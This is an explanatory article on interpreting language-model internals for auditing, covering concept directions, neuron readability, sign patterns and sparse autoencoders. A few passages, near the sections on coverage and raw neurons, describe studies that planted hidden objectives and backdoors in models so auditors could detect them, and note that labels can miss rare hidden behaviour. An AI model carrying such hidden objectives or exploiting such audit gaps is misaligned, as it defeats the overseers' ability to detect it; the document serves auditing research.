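# Latent dimensions and named-concept directions in language models: which can be audited, and at what cost in coverage

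## What are latent dimensions and named-concept directions?

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, that summarises the token and its context. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that researchers often study, this list has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a table of output weights to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next.

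Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers. Interpretability researchers try to describe them in terms a person can follow, commonly using latent dimensions or named-concept directions. A latent dimension is a coordinate or direction that training or a fitting procedure found, with no meaning assigned in advance. A named-concept direction is one that somebody built or trained to represent a concept they had specified in words, such as formal tone or ranked-choice voting. Many systems contain both. The difference matters for auditing because an outsider must be able to read a description, test it against the model's behaviour and reproduce it.

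### Scores, coordinates and residuals

A hidden state with three entries is an arrow in three-dimensional space, and the same geometry holds for one with 4,096 entries. A direction is another arrow in that space. We project the state onto a direction of length one by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. The result measures how far the state extends in that direction.

Suppose a hidden state is h = (3, 1, 2) and there are two named directions, c1 = (1, 0, 0) for "legal language" and c2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "formal tone". The projection onto c1 is 3, and the projection onto c2 is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The directions overlap, as one would expect of legal and formal writing, so each score includes part of what the other measures. As a result, 3 × c1 + 2.6 × c2 = (4.56, 2.08, 0), which is larger than h in the first two entries, the only ones these directions can represent.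 The scores therefore can't be read as separate amounts of legal language and formal tone that add up to the state.

The coordinates a and b are the amounts of c1 and c2 that do rebuild the state, so that a × c1 + b × c2 = (3, 1, 0). The second entry requires 0.8b = 1, so b = 1.25, and the first requires a + 0.6b = 3, so a = 2.25. Formal tone therefore has a score of 2.6 and a coordinate of 1.25. Both are correct, but they differ because the score depends only on the state and c2, whereas the coordinate also depends on the other directions in the set. Without c1, the best coordinate for c2 rises to 2.6. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a decoding probe, which maps a hidden state to a property, and an encoding probe, which maps properties back to a hidden state, and argues that the two can be used to answer complementary questions.

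In mathematics, a basis is a set of directions from which every state can be rebuilt in exactly one way. A concept basis is more loosely defined as the set of named directions in use, which may overlap or fail to span the space. The pair above does both. No combination of c1 and c2 has a nonzero third entry, so the residual is (0, 0, 2). The squared length of h is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, and the named pair captures 10 of that, or 71 per cent.

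That percentage is a poor guide to what the model will write. Suppose the output weights for some token are (1, 0, 2). Its logit is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7, to which legal language contributes 2.25, formal tone 0.75 and the residual 4. The named concepts account for 71 per cent of the squared length but only 43 per cent of this logit. (Contributions can also be negative, in which case a percentage of a single logit means little.) *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer Guide Labs, gives the same sum in general form, as one contribution for each concept plus a residual. Coverage is the share of a model's output or predictive performance, rather than of squared length, that named concepts account for.

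### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that a direction can represent a concept. The classic evidence comes from word vectors of the early 2010s, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its current form, in which each feature of the input has its own direction and the hidden state is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is active. Only this sum has to be linear, so a model may use any amount of non-linear computation to detect sarcasm, for example, before it writes the result along a direction. The paper's main argument for this view is that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, so the next layer can pick up a linearly written feature in a single step.

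In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) model text as generated by hidden discrete concepts. They derive that, under several regularity assumptions, the hidden states of a model that has learned next-token prediction are approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. The overlap between c1 and c2 is an exaggerated case. The model can tolerate the interference if few features are active at once. *How Many Features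 Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model writes features linearly from the claim that later layers can read them linearly, and finds that an exponential number of features is possible even when both hold.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Several language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes more than one direction, and numbers on a spiral. Many cases support the weak version, including sentiment, truthfulness, and latitude and longitude, but it is nearly impossible to refute because any feature that isn't a linear direction can be excluded from the "some".

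Their remedy is to limit the claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data, and their examples show why each limit is needed. Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from hidden states, on a model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Probes for "black" and "white" stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent. The model represented the stones relative to the player whose turn it was. Anyone who names concepts in advance can therefore miss a concept that the model represents in slightly different terms.

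*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a direction added to a hidden state and a direction used to read it are different mathematical objects, though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we double the first entry of every hidden state in our example and halve every later weight that multiplies it, the state becomes (6, 1, 2), the weights for our token become (0.5, 0, 2), and the logit is still 7. When c1 is used for adding, it must double to (2, 0, 0). When it is used for reading, it must halve to (0.5, 0, 0) to still return 3. The coordinates 2.25 and 1.25 and the contributions to the logit stay the same, but the share of squared length rises from 71 to 90 per cent, even though the model computes exactly what it did before. In real models, the paper shows that this freedom exists for the query and key vectors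 inside attention layers, and that the transformation in question leaves the main hidden state between layers unchanged. Claims that rest on angles or lengths need to be checked against such changes, and few papers report doing so.

### Unnamed, named afterwards, named in advance

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts methods into those that split a network into parts and then determine what the parts do, and those that start from a concept and look for the part that matches it. For an auditor, it helps to distinguish methods by when a dimension or direction gets its name, which gives three cases.

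Some latent dimensions are never named individually. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of what different people prefer in chatbot answers. The model scores an answer by projecting its hidden state onto a few learned directions and weighting the results separately for each person. Mixing the learned directions with one another in any reversible way, then undoing the mixing in the weights, leaves the predictions unchanged. A single learned direction therefore has no fixed meaning to name. The researchers instead interpret what the data determine, which is the space the directions span and the combined direction for each person or for the whole population.

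Other dimensions are named only after they have been learned. They usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct hidden states from a few active features in a large dictionary. A second language model then generates a description of each feature, such as "legal clauses", from the passages on which it is most active. The description is a hypothesis about what the existing feature represents. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this practice for features and for single neurons.

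For a named-concept direction, someone specifies the concept before finding the direction. They collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, then compute a direction that separates the two groups, for instance by subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's. Alternatively, the developer trains the model itself to compute with the concept, as Guide Labs did with its language model Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a card that gives human readers a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. Their pipeline produces the cards before it trains the model.

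A single study can combine these cases. Eldagla and colleagues compared their learned population direction with eleven named directions and 10,000 random ones, and also broke it down into sparse autoencoder features.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe that reads a concept accurately shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not whether the model uses it. In the example, a probe can read the second entry of h perfectly, but the output weights (1, 0, 2) have a zero in that place, so changing the entry doesn't change that logit. If every later weight on the entry were also zero, the model's output would never depend on it, and the probe would still be just as accurate.

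Real models contain such material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that hidden states contain more information than the next-token predictions show. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy even from randomised representations, which suggests that part of a probe's success can come from the probe itself.

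To show that a model uses a direction, one has to intervene by changing the hidden state along that direction, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Lee and colleagues include this requirement in their definition, which has one clause for whether a feature is linearly readable and another for whether the model's output depends on it. But an edit that produces a hidden state unlike any seen in training may show little beyond how the model behaves when disturbed. A direction can also steer a model successfully without being one the model relies on in normal operation. The gap between what can be read from hidden states and what the model uses is just as wide for latent dimensions, since a dictionary can reconstruct hidden states well even if its entries are not the units in which the model computes.

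### Five properties of an auditable description

"Auditable" covers five requirements, each of which a description can meet or fail separately: the name should be accurate, the model should use the dimension, the set of dimensions should cover enough of the model's output, a second team should get the same result, and the description should be able to reveal unexpected content.

Madsen and colleagues list five conditions that overlap with the ones here. Three of them define what use requires: the variable takes part in computing the output (nativeness), the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance (agreement), and training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention (validity). The fourth, interpretation, requires an accurate name. The fifth, coverage, requires the explanation to account for a minimum share of the prediction and the residual to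 be reported. Their list includes neither surprise nor reproduction, though they argue that a fixed concept library keeps explanations comparable between training runs. An auditor who suspects that a model has learned something its developer did not intend will want both conditions.

The two kinds of description can differ on each property because they are produced differently. An unnamed dimension cannot have a wrong name, but the reader learns nothing from it. A name given afterwards depends on the sample of texts and, as Feldhus and Kopf report, on the prompt and the model that writes the description. A name given in advance determines which texts are used to build the direction. The direction can then pick up whatever else those texts have in common, or carry information beyond its name (leakage).

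Methods also differ in whether the model has to use the dimensions to make its prediction. If the developer routes the prediction through a set of scores, the model has to use them, whether or not a person named them beforehand. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) does this with learned dimensions that are named later, and states that the underlying network can still compute in other terms. Extracting a direction from a finished model doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, however the direction was named.

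A fitted set can have as many dimensions as it takes to reconstruct the hidden state h. If h has three dimensions, for example, any three perpendicular axes reconstruct it completely, regardless of what they mean. A named set covers only the concepts its makers thought of, and each additional name requires more labelled text. Some designs add an unnamed channel for the remainder, which restores predictive performance but doesn't increase the coverage of the named part.

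It is hard to say whether latent dimensions or named-concept directions are easier to reproduce. Sparse autoencoders can learn different features from different random starting points. Named-concept directions can also vary, even though one team can give another the concept's definition. When Eldagla and colleagues varied the language model that wrote the contrasting texts, their named directions shifted by more than the alignments they were trying to measure.

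Probing for a list of named concepts can find only what someone was already looking for, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out. A large residual shows that something is missing from the list, but not what. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of latent features, which don't depend on such a list. The researchers trained hidden objectives into two models, including the promotion of a fictional dessert brand that no sensible concept list would have contained, and fitted the features on neutral text only. The planted objectives appeared in their own latents, which were on average 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on the relevant answers as on controls. However, the researchers knew what they had planted, and an auditor who didn't would still have to work out what the latent represented.

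## Can latent dimensions be read as they stand?

An auditor with access to the weights can record all 4,096 entries of a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B without labelling any text or training a second network. But many latent dimensions are not tied to any meaning, so their entries are not worth reading.

### The rotation problem

Suppose a fitting procedure has learned k directions in the space of hidden states. We write them side by side as the columns of a matrix V and collect their weights in a list w. The prediction for a hidden state h is then

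h · (Vw),

the projection of h onto the single combined direction Vw. Now take any k × k matrix R that has an inverse R⁻¹, replace V with VR, and replace w with R⁻¹w. The combined direction becomes

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = V(RR⁻¹)w = Vw.

Replacing V with VR can turn its columns into any other k directions with the same span, without changing the prediction for any text. More data of the same kind can't help us choose between V and VR, because both fit it equally well.

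Let the learned directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights 3 and 1, so that Vw = (3, 1). The prediction for the hidden state (2, 1) is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Let R be the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which rotates the plane by about 37 degrees. The new directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the new weights are 3 and −1. The same hidden state has projections of 2.2 and −0.4 on these directions, so the prediction is still 3 × 2.2 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 7. A report that a higher value on dimension 2 raises the prediction would be true of the first fit and false of the second, though both fits give the same prediction for every text. A penalty on large weights wouldn't distinguish the fits either, since the squared weights add up to 10 in both.

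Eldagla and colleagues left their learned directions unnamed for this reason. To get fixed axes, a researcher has to add a requirement that one rotation meets better than the others. In sparse autoencoders, the requirement is that few features be active at once.

Principal component analysis (PCA) instead uses variance, finding the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If no two of these variances are equal, the axes are unique apart from their signs, so a second team with the same data will find the same ones. The axes still have no names, and they need not match any concept. For example, the earlier directions for legal language and formal tone, without their third entry, are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the amounts of the two vary independently with equal variance, the first principal component lies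 along (2, 1), the sum of the two directions, and carries 80 per cent of the variance. It represents "legal and formal". The second lies along (1, −2), their difference, and represents "legal rather than formal". PCA could not have returned the original pair, because its axes have to be perpendicular and those two are not.

### Which axes the architecture fixes

The main hidden state, called the residual stream because each layer adds its output to it, has the same freedom in principle. Every layer reads the state through one matrix of weights and writes to it through another. If we rotate the state and build the opposite rotation into all the matrices that read it, the model's internal numbers change but its output stays exactly the same. This still works in the many models that rescale the state by its overall size before each layer reads it, because rotation doesn't change that size and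 the next matrix can absorb any scaling of individual entries. The architecture therefore gives individual entries no special status over other directions. Training might still do so, since common optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size separately for each coordinate, so whether the entries of a trained model's residual stream mean anything has to be tested empirically.

Neurons are different because the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately. In a language model, "neurons" usually means the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer. Rotating their values before the function and rotating back afterwards can change the result. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). If we first rotate (2, −1) to (1, −2) with R⁻¹, ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating back gives (0.8, 0.6) instead of (2,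 0). We therefore can't mix neurons freely and keep the same model.

In most current models, a neuron takes two projections of the incoming state, the gate and the up projection. It passes the gate through a smooth function that is close to zero for clearly negative inputs, then multiplies the result by the up projection to get its activation. It adds a fixed output vector, scaled by this activation, to the residual stream. Roughly, the gate determines whether the neuron acts, and the up projection determines how strongly and with which sign. A positive activation adds the output vector and a negative one subtracts it; researchers call these the neuron's two poles. We can swap the poles by reversing the signs of the up projection and the output vector together, and we can renumber the neurons, but each neuron remains a distinct unit. If any latent dimensions can be read as they stand, neurons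 are the best candidates.

### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A fixed axis, such as a neuron, can still be hard to interpret. Researchers have often found that the inputs that activate a neuron most are a mixture of unrelated things, and they call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, mentions other neurons that respond to clusters as different as "poetry" and "dice".

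The usual explanation was superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents three features. If their directions are spread as far apart as possible, they can be A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the value −0.5 when either B or C is active, so a negative value can indicate either of two features that may be unrelated. The second neuron distinguishes B from C, but neither neuron alone is enough to tell which features are active. If training paired B and C only because they rarely occur together, an auditor who identified one would learn nothing about the other.

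A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, which is why the post distinguishes the two. A two-neuron layer can represent two features without superposition, yet if those features lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons will respond to both features. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition, and finding neurons that each respond to one feature would be weak evidence against it.

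### The argument that neurons are already readable

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he labels a working hypothesis. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shape" is therefore a better description than "cats and cars", because it also covers cases that are neither.

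The essay's larger claim is that the things sharing a neuron are mostly related. Cammarata argues that a neuron starts with one pattern and then extends to related ones, which he calls recursive generalisation. Superposition would instead put unrelated things in one neuron because they rarely occur together. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Another seemed to mix words containing "pr" with encoded web addresses and some Bengali, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

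Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata puts the share at 99 to 100 per cent after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If superposition were the cause, with too few neurons forcing the network to pack unrelated features together, a better architecture of the same size should not have made nearly all the neurons easy to interpret.

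For language models he reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit tested separately whether one main job could explain what activates each pole of a neuron. Small related offshoots didn't count against a pole. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that these shares depend on the chosen thresholds.

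In Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) group similar circuits that a neuron takes part in into "modes" and compare the results with those for random directions. They test written descriptions of neurons in four ways, including simulating a neuron's activations and composing new inputs for it, and conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. One neuron, for Colorado, has a rare second mode for "tornado". An auditor who labelled it "Colorado" would be right nearly all the time, but labels like this could miss a hidden behaviour, which a model also shows only rarely.

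*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of them didn't mention John, but its output is the same in both cases. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts, which this test wouldn't detect.

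### Why 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent are not comparable

Much of the excitement about the essay came from comparing its 90 per cent with a figure from 2023. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7 per cent, captured more than half the variance in their neuron's activity.

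The model, the tools, the unit (a whole neuron in one case, a pole in the other) and the standard all changed between the two figures. The old standard tested how well an explanation predicted a neuron's activity. If a neuron fires weakly on all colour words and very strongly on "vermilion", the explanation "colour words" is true and names a single function, but it would fail the old standard because it misses most of the variance. It would probably pass the new one, with "vermilion" as a special case. A pole can also have one main function while part of its activity comes from offshoots that its short label doesn't predict.

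One comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that about 70 per cent had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The network hadn't changed since 2023, so the whole rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different standard. Cleaner neurons in a newer and larger model can explain at most the remaining 20 points, and some of those may come from the switch from neurons to poles. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the standard, someone would have to score the new descriptions on GPT-2 XL by variance captured.

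Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The danger is that, with enough ingenuity, one can find a common thread in almost any list. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to the essay, unintentionally shows this when it invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then explains that all of them are made in Italy. A description is useful when it predicts new cases, including cases where the neuron should not fire, and the V-shape reading does this better than a label fitted to a list after the fact.

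The mixtures may not be random, however. *Signal in the Noise*, a 2026 conference paper, looked for concepts that seem unrelated to people but interfere with each other inside a model. Interventions based on patterns shared by two small models also changed the behaviour of larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, without access to the larger models' internals. Purely random mixtures should differ from one training run to the next, so this result is evidence against them. It also means that different models can group the same concepts together even when people see no connection between those concepts.

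Even if every neuron represented a single concept, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions. If 70 per cent of the model's neurons represented different concepts, more than 200,000 concepts would pass through those dimensions, too many for all of their directions to be perpendicular.

### Reading the signs of single dimensions

*Bag of Dims*, a paper by Nalagatla at Amazon Web Services, makes the boldest claim for the residual stream. It treats the sign of each entry in the hidden state as the content and the size as the confidence. In this account, a feature is a set of entries with a characteristic pattern of signs.

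To find the pattern for "animal", the method runs every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and records the sign of each entry at one layer. It then takes 50 animal tokens and checks how well each entry separates them from the rest of the vocabulary. If an entry is positive for 90 per cent of the animal tokens and 40 per cent of the others, its separation score is (1 + 0.9 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Entries that score at least 0.75 become part of the pattern. A new token's score is the share of these entries whose sign matches the pattern, and it uses no trained weights.

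Nalagatla tested 175 categories on four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The best single entry for a category averaged a separation score of 0.77 to 0.84, and the full patterns scored 0.975 to 0.993. As a control, Nalagatla repeated the procedure with 100 random sets of tokens. The 99th percentile of their scores was between 0.64 and 0.69, below the weakest real category on each model. A trained probe scored 0.9997, only slightly better than the sign patterns' 0.981.

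He also replaced every entry of the final hidden state with plus or minus one and had the model predict the next token from the result. The right token was among the top five in 60 to 93 per cent of 200 prompts, compared with 100 per cent for the intact state and zero for shuffled signs. Flipping a feature's signs while the model ran suppressed the concept in all four models. Flipping a separate set of entries did not suppress it, and neither did a change of the same size that kept the signs the same.

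These controls are strong evidence that the signs carry information the model uses, but weaker evidence that the given axes are special. Two hidden states at an angle of θ degrees have the same sign on a randomly chosen axis with probability 1 − θ/180, so states 60 degrees apart agree on about two-thirds of random axes and perpendicular states on half. With thousands of axes, counting agreements gives a good estimate of the angle in almost any rotation. Sign-reading could therefore work largely because similar tokens have similar hidden states, whatever the individual entries represent. The controls with random token sets and shuffled signs don't test this possibility, but repeating the procedure after applying one random rotation to all the hidden states would.

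The trained probe's weights had the same signs as Nalagatla's patterns on 99.9 per cent of the most informative entries. He takes this as evidence that no rotation is needed, but a probe would show the same agreement in any set of axes whose entries are nearly independent. His measurements show that these entries are nearly independent, since the signs of two entries share on average less than 0.006 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit.

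The size of the patterns also limits what anyone can read from one entry. When the method started from random tokens without any labels, it found 1,500 features in each model. An average feature took up about 609 of 2,560 entries in Gemma 3 4B and 2,826 of 5,120 in Qwen3-32B, so each entry belongs to hundreds of features on average. Counting sign agreements amounts to projecting the signs onto a list of plus ones, minus ones and zeros. When that list is built from 50 hand-picked animal tokens, it is a named-concept direction in the sense used here, and one that needs very few examples. The entries for a feature also change almost completely from layer to layer, with an average overlap of about 4 per cent, so an auditor has to rebuild the list at each layer.

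### What an auditor can do with raw dimensions

Raw neurons already have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods.

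An auditor can also compare a fine-tuned model with its original neuron by neuron, because fine-tuning starts from the original's weights and each neuron keeps its place. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that had been given hidden behaviours such as backdoors, and it helped an auditor find those behaviours. If two models were trained separately, neuron 2,760 in one has no particular relation to neuron 2,760 in the other. For fitted directions, the auditor should report the span and the combined direction Vw, and leave the individual columns unnamed unless something in the method uniquely determines them.

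The amount of reading is a harder limit. Tigges and colleagues found that a model with 35 billion parameters needed only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts it selected for each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9 per cent. The test left untouched one component that is active for every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. The study measures how many neurons matter, not whether each has one meaning, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's audit. But explaining a single token in a larger model requires reading many more neurons.

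Even an accurate label for every neuron would not show what neurons do together. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a dangerous plan when it fires along with one for socks. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons to check for such combinations.

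## How well do names given to latent features afterwards hold up?

Reading neurons one by one takes too long in a large model, and some neurons may still mix meanings. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular alternative because an auditor has to read only the few features active at a given token. An auditor who relies on a feature's name trusts both the procedure that found the feature and the one that described it.

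### From hidden states to features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder multiplies the hidden state h by a table of weights E, adds a constant to each result, and applies a rule f that sets most of the results to zero:

z = f(Eh + b).

The decoder then rebuilds the state by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's entry in z:

ĥ = Dz + c.

A feature is one position in the list z. Its row of E determines when it is active, and its column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B, 32 times the number of entries in the hidden state, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

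In the standard version, f is ReLU, and training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the entries in z. In the earlier example, the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87) had to share two neurons. If the hidden state is 2 × B = (−1, 1.74) and the encoder uses these same directions and no constants, the projections are about −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative projections to zero, which gives z = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns the original state. B can now be distinguished from C using z, which was not possible using the first neuron alone.

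The penalty is needed because A, B and C add up to zero. The list (1, 3, 1) therefore rebuilds the state just as well as (0, 2, 0), but its entries add up to 5 instead of 2. The penalty also makes active features look slightly weaker than they are. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 when B's entry is 2 and 0.1975 when it is 1.95, so training pushes the entry below 2. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

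None of these rules refers to meaning. Researchers hope that the features that reconstruct hidden states most efficiently are also the ones the model uses in its computation.

### From features to names

Korznikov and colleagues followed a typical naming procedure. For each feature, they collected up to 15 passages on which it was most active and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of what the passages share. They then gave a separate GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 test passages, 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 that did not activate it. This second model predicted which passages activated the feature, and its accuracy was the description's score.

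Suppose the description is "legal clauses", and the scoring model marks 40 of the 100 passages as active, 36 of them correctly. Precision, the share of marked passages that activate the feature, is 36/40, or 90 per cent. Recall, the share of activating passages that the model marks, is 36/50, or 72 per cent. The model is also right about 46 of the 50 inactive passages, so its overall score is 82 per cent. Low precision suggests that a description is too broad, and low recall suggests that it is too narrow.

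The precision of 90 per cent holds only because half the test passages activate the feature. If only one passage in a thousand did so in ordinary text, 100,000 passages would include 100 active ones and 99,900 inactive ones. The model would correctly mark 72 of the active passages and wrongly mark 7,992, or 8 per cent, of the inactive ones. Precision would drop to 0.9 per cent, even though the feature and its name, "legal clauses", had not changed. An auditor should therefore ask how often the feature is active before relying on a score from a balanced test.

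The 2023 project on GPT-2 XL used a stricter test, in which a language model had to predict how strongly each neuron activated at each token. Feldhus and Kopf note that the predictions reached a correlation of 0.8 with the real values for only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3 per cent. They also point out that whenever a score relies on a second language model, a high value may reflect that model's skill at matching patterns rather than a good description.

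### Features with several meanings

A method that writes one description per feature cannot show that a feature has several meanings. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) write five descriptions per feature. (This PRISM is unrelated to the dataset of human preferences with the same name.) They sample 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of a feature's activations, sort them by meaning into five clusters, and have a language model describe each cluster from the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but it responded to quantities and indefinite articles, among other things. It is debatable whether those two are separate meanings, since "a" began as a form of "one".

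To test a description, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten passages that fit it, then compare the feature's activation on those passages with its activation on 1,000 random ones. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature activates more on the passage written to fit, so 0.5 is roughly chance. The table compares PRISM with earlier methods that produce a single description per feature.

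| Features tested | Single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The paper's main results use the best of PRISM's five descriptions, which gives it five attempts while the methods it is compared with get one. With ten fitting passages, a useless description's score would vary by about 0.09 around 0.5, and the best of five useless descriptions would average about 0.61. The neurons in both models score above that, but the SAE features, which researchers train to have cleaner meanings, score below it. The measure may cause part of this shortfall, because a sparse feature can be exactly zero on both passages in a pair, and the published formula counts a tie as a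 failure.

Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons have more reliable descriptions than SAE features, though they did not test both in the same model. The five descriptions of a Gemma Scope feature resembled one another more than those in any other group. In PRISM, such similarity counts as a sign that the feature has a single meaning. Yet descriptions can evidently agree with one another and still predict the feature badly.

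Descriptions also fit a feature's strongest activations better than its weaker ones. This is expected when the language model is given only strong examples, but a feature may be weakly active far more often than strongly active.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a value called the seed. If the features belonged to the model, two training runs that differ only in the seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared such runs. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on one of the MLPs in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. They found that features also depended on the seed across three language models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended on it more than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They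 conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the space of hidden states, but not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

A second team can still check a finding if the first team publishes its SAE, since the same weights always give the same features. But it can't expect to find the same feature by training its own SAE. An auditor also can't conclude that a model lacks a concept just because one SAE has no feature for it.

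The features that do recur seem to be the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in a separately trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden state and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In an artificial example with known features, some groups of unstable features spanned the same small subspace in every run, but the individual features pointed in different directions within it. Sparsity therefore fixes the axes in much of the space, but the rotation problem remains in the rest.

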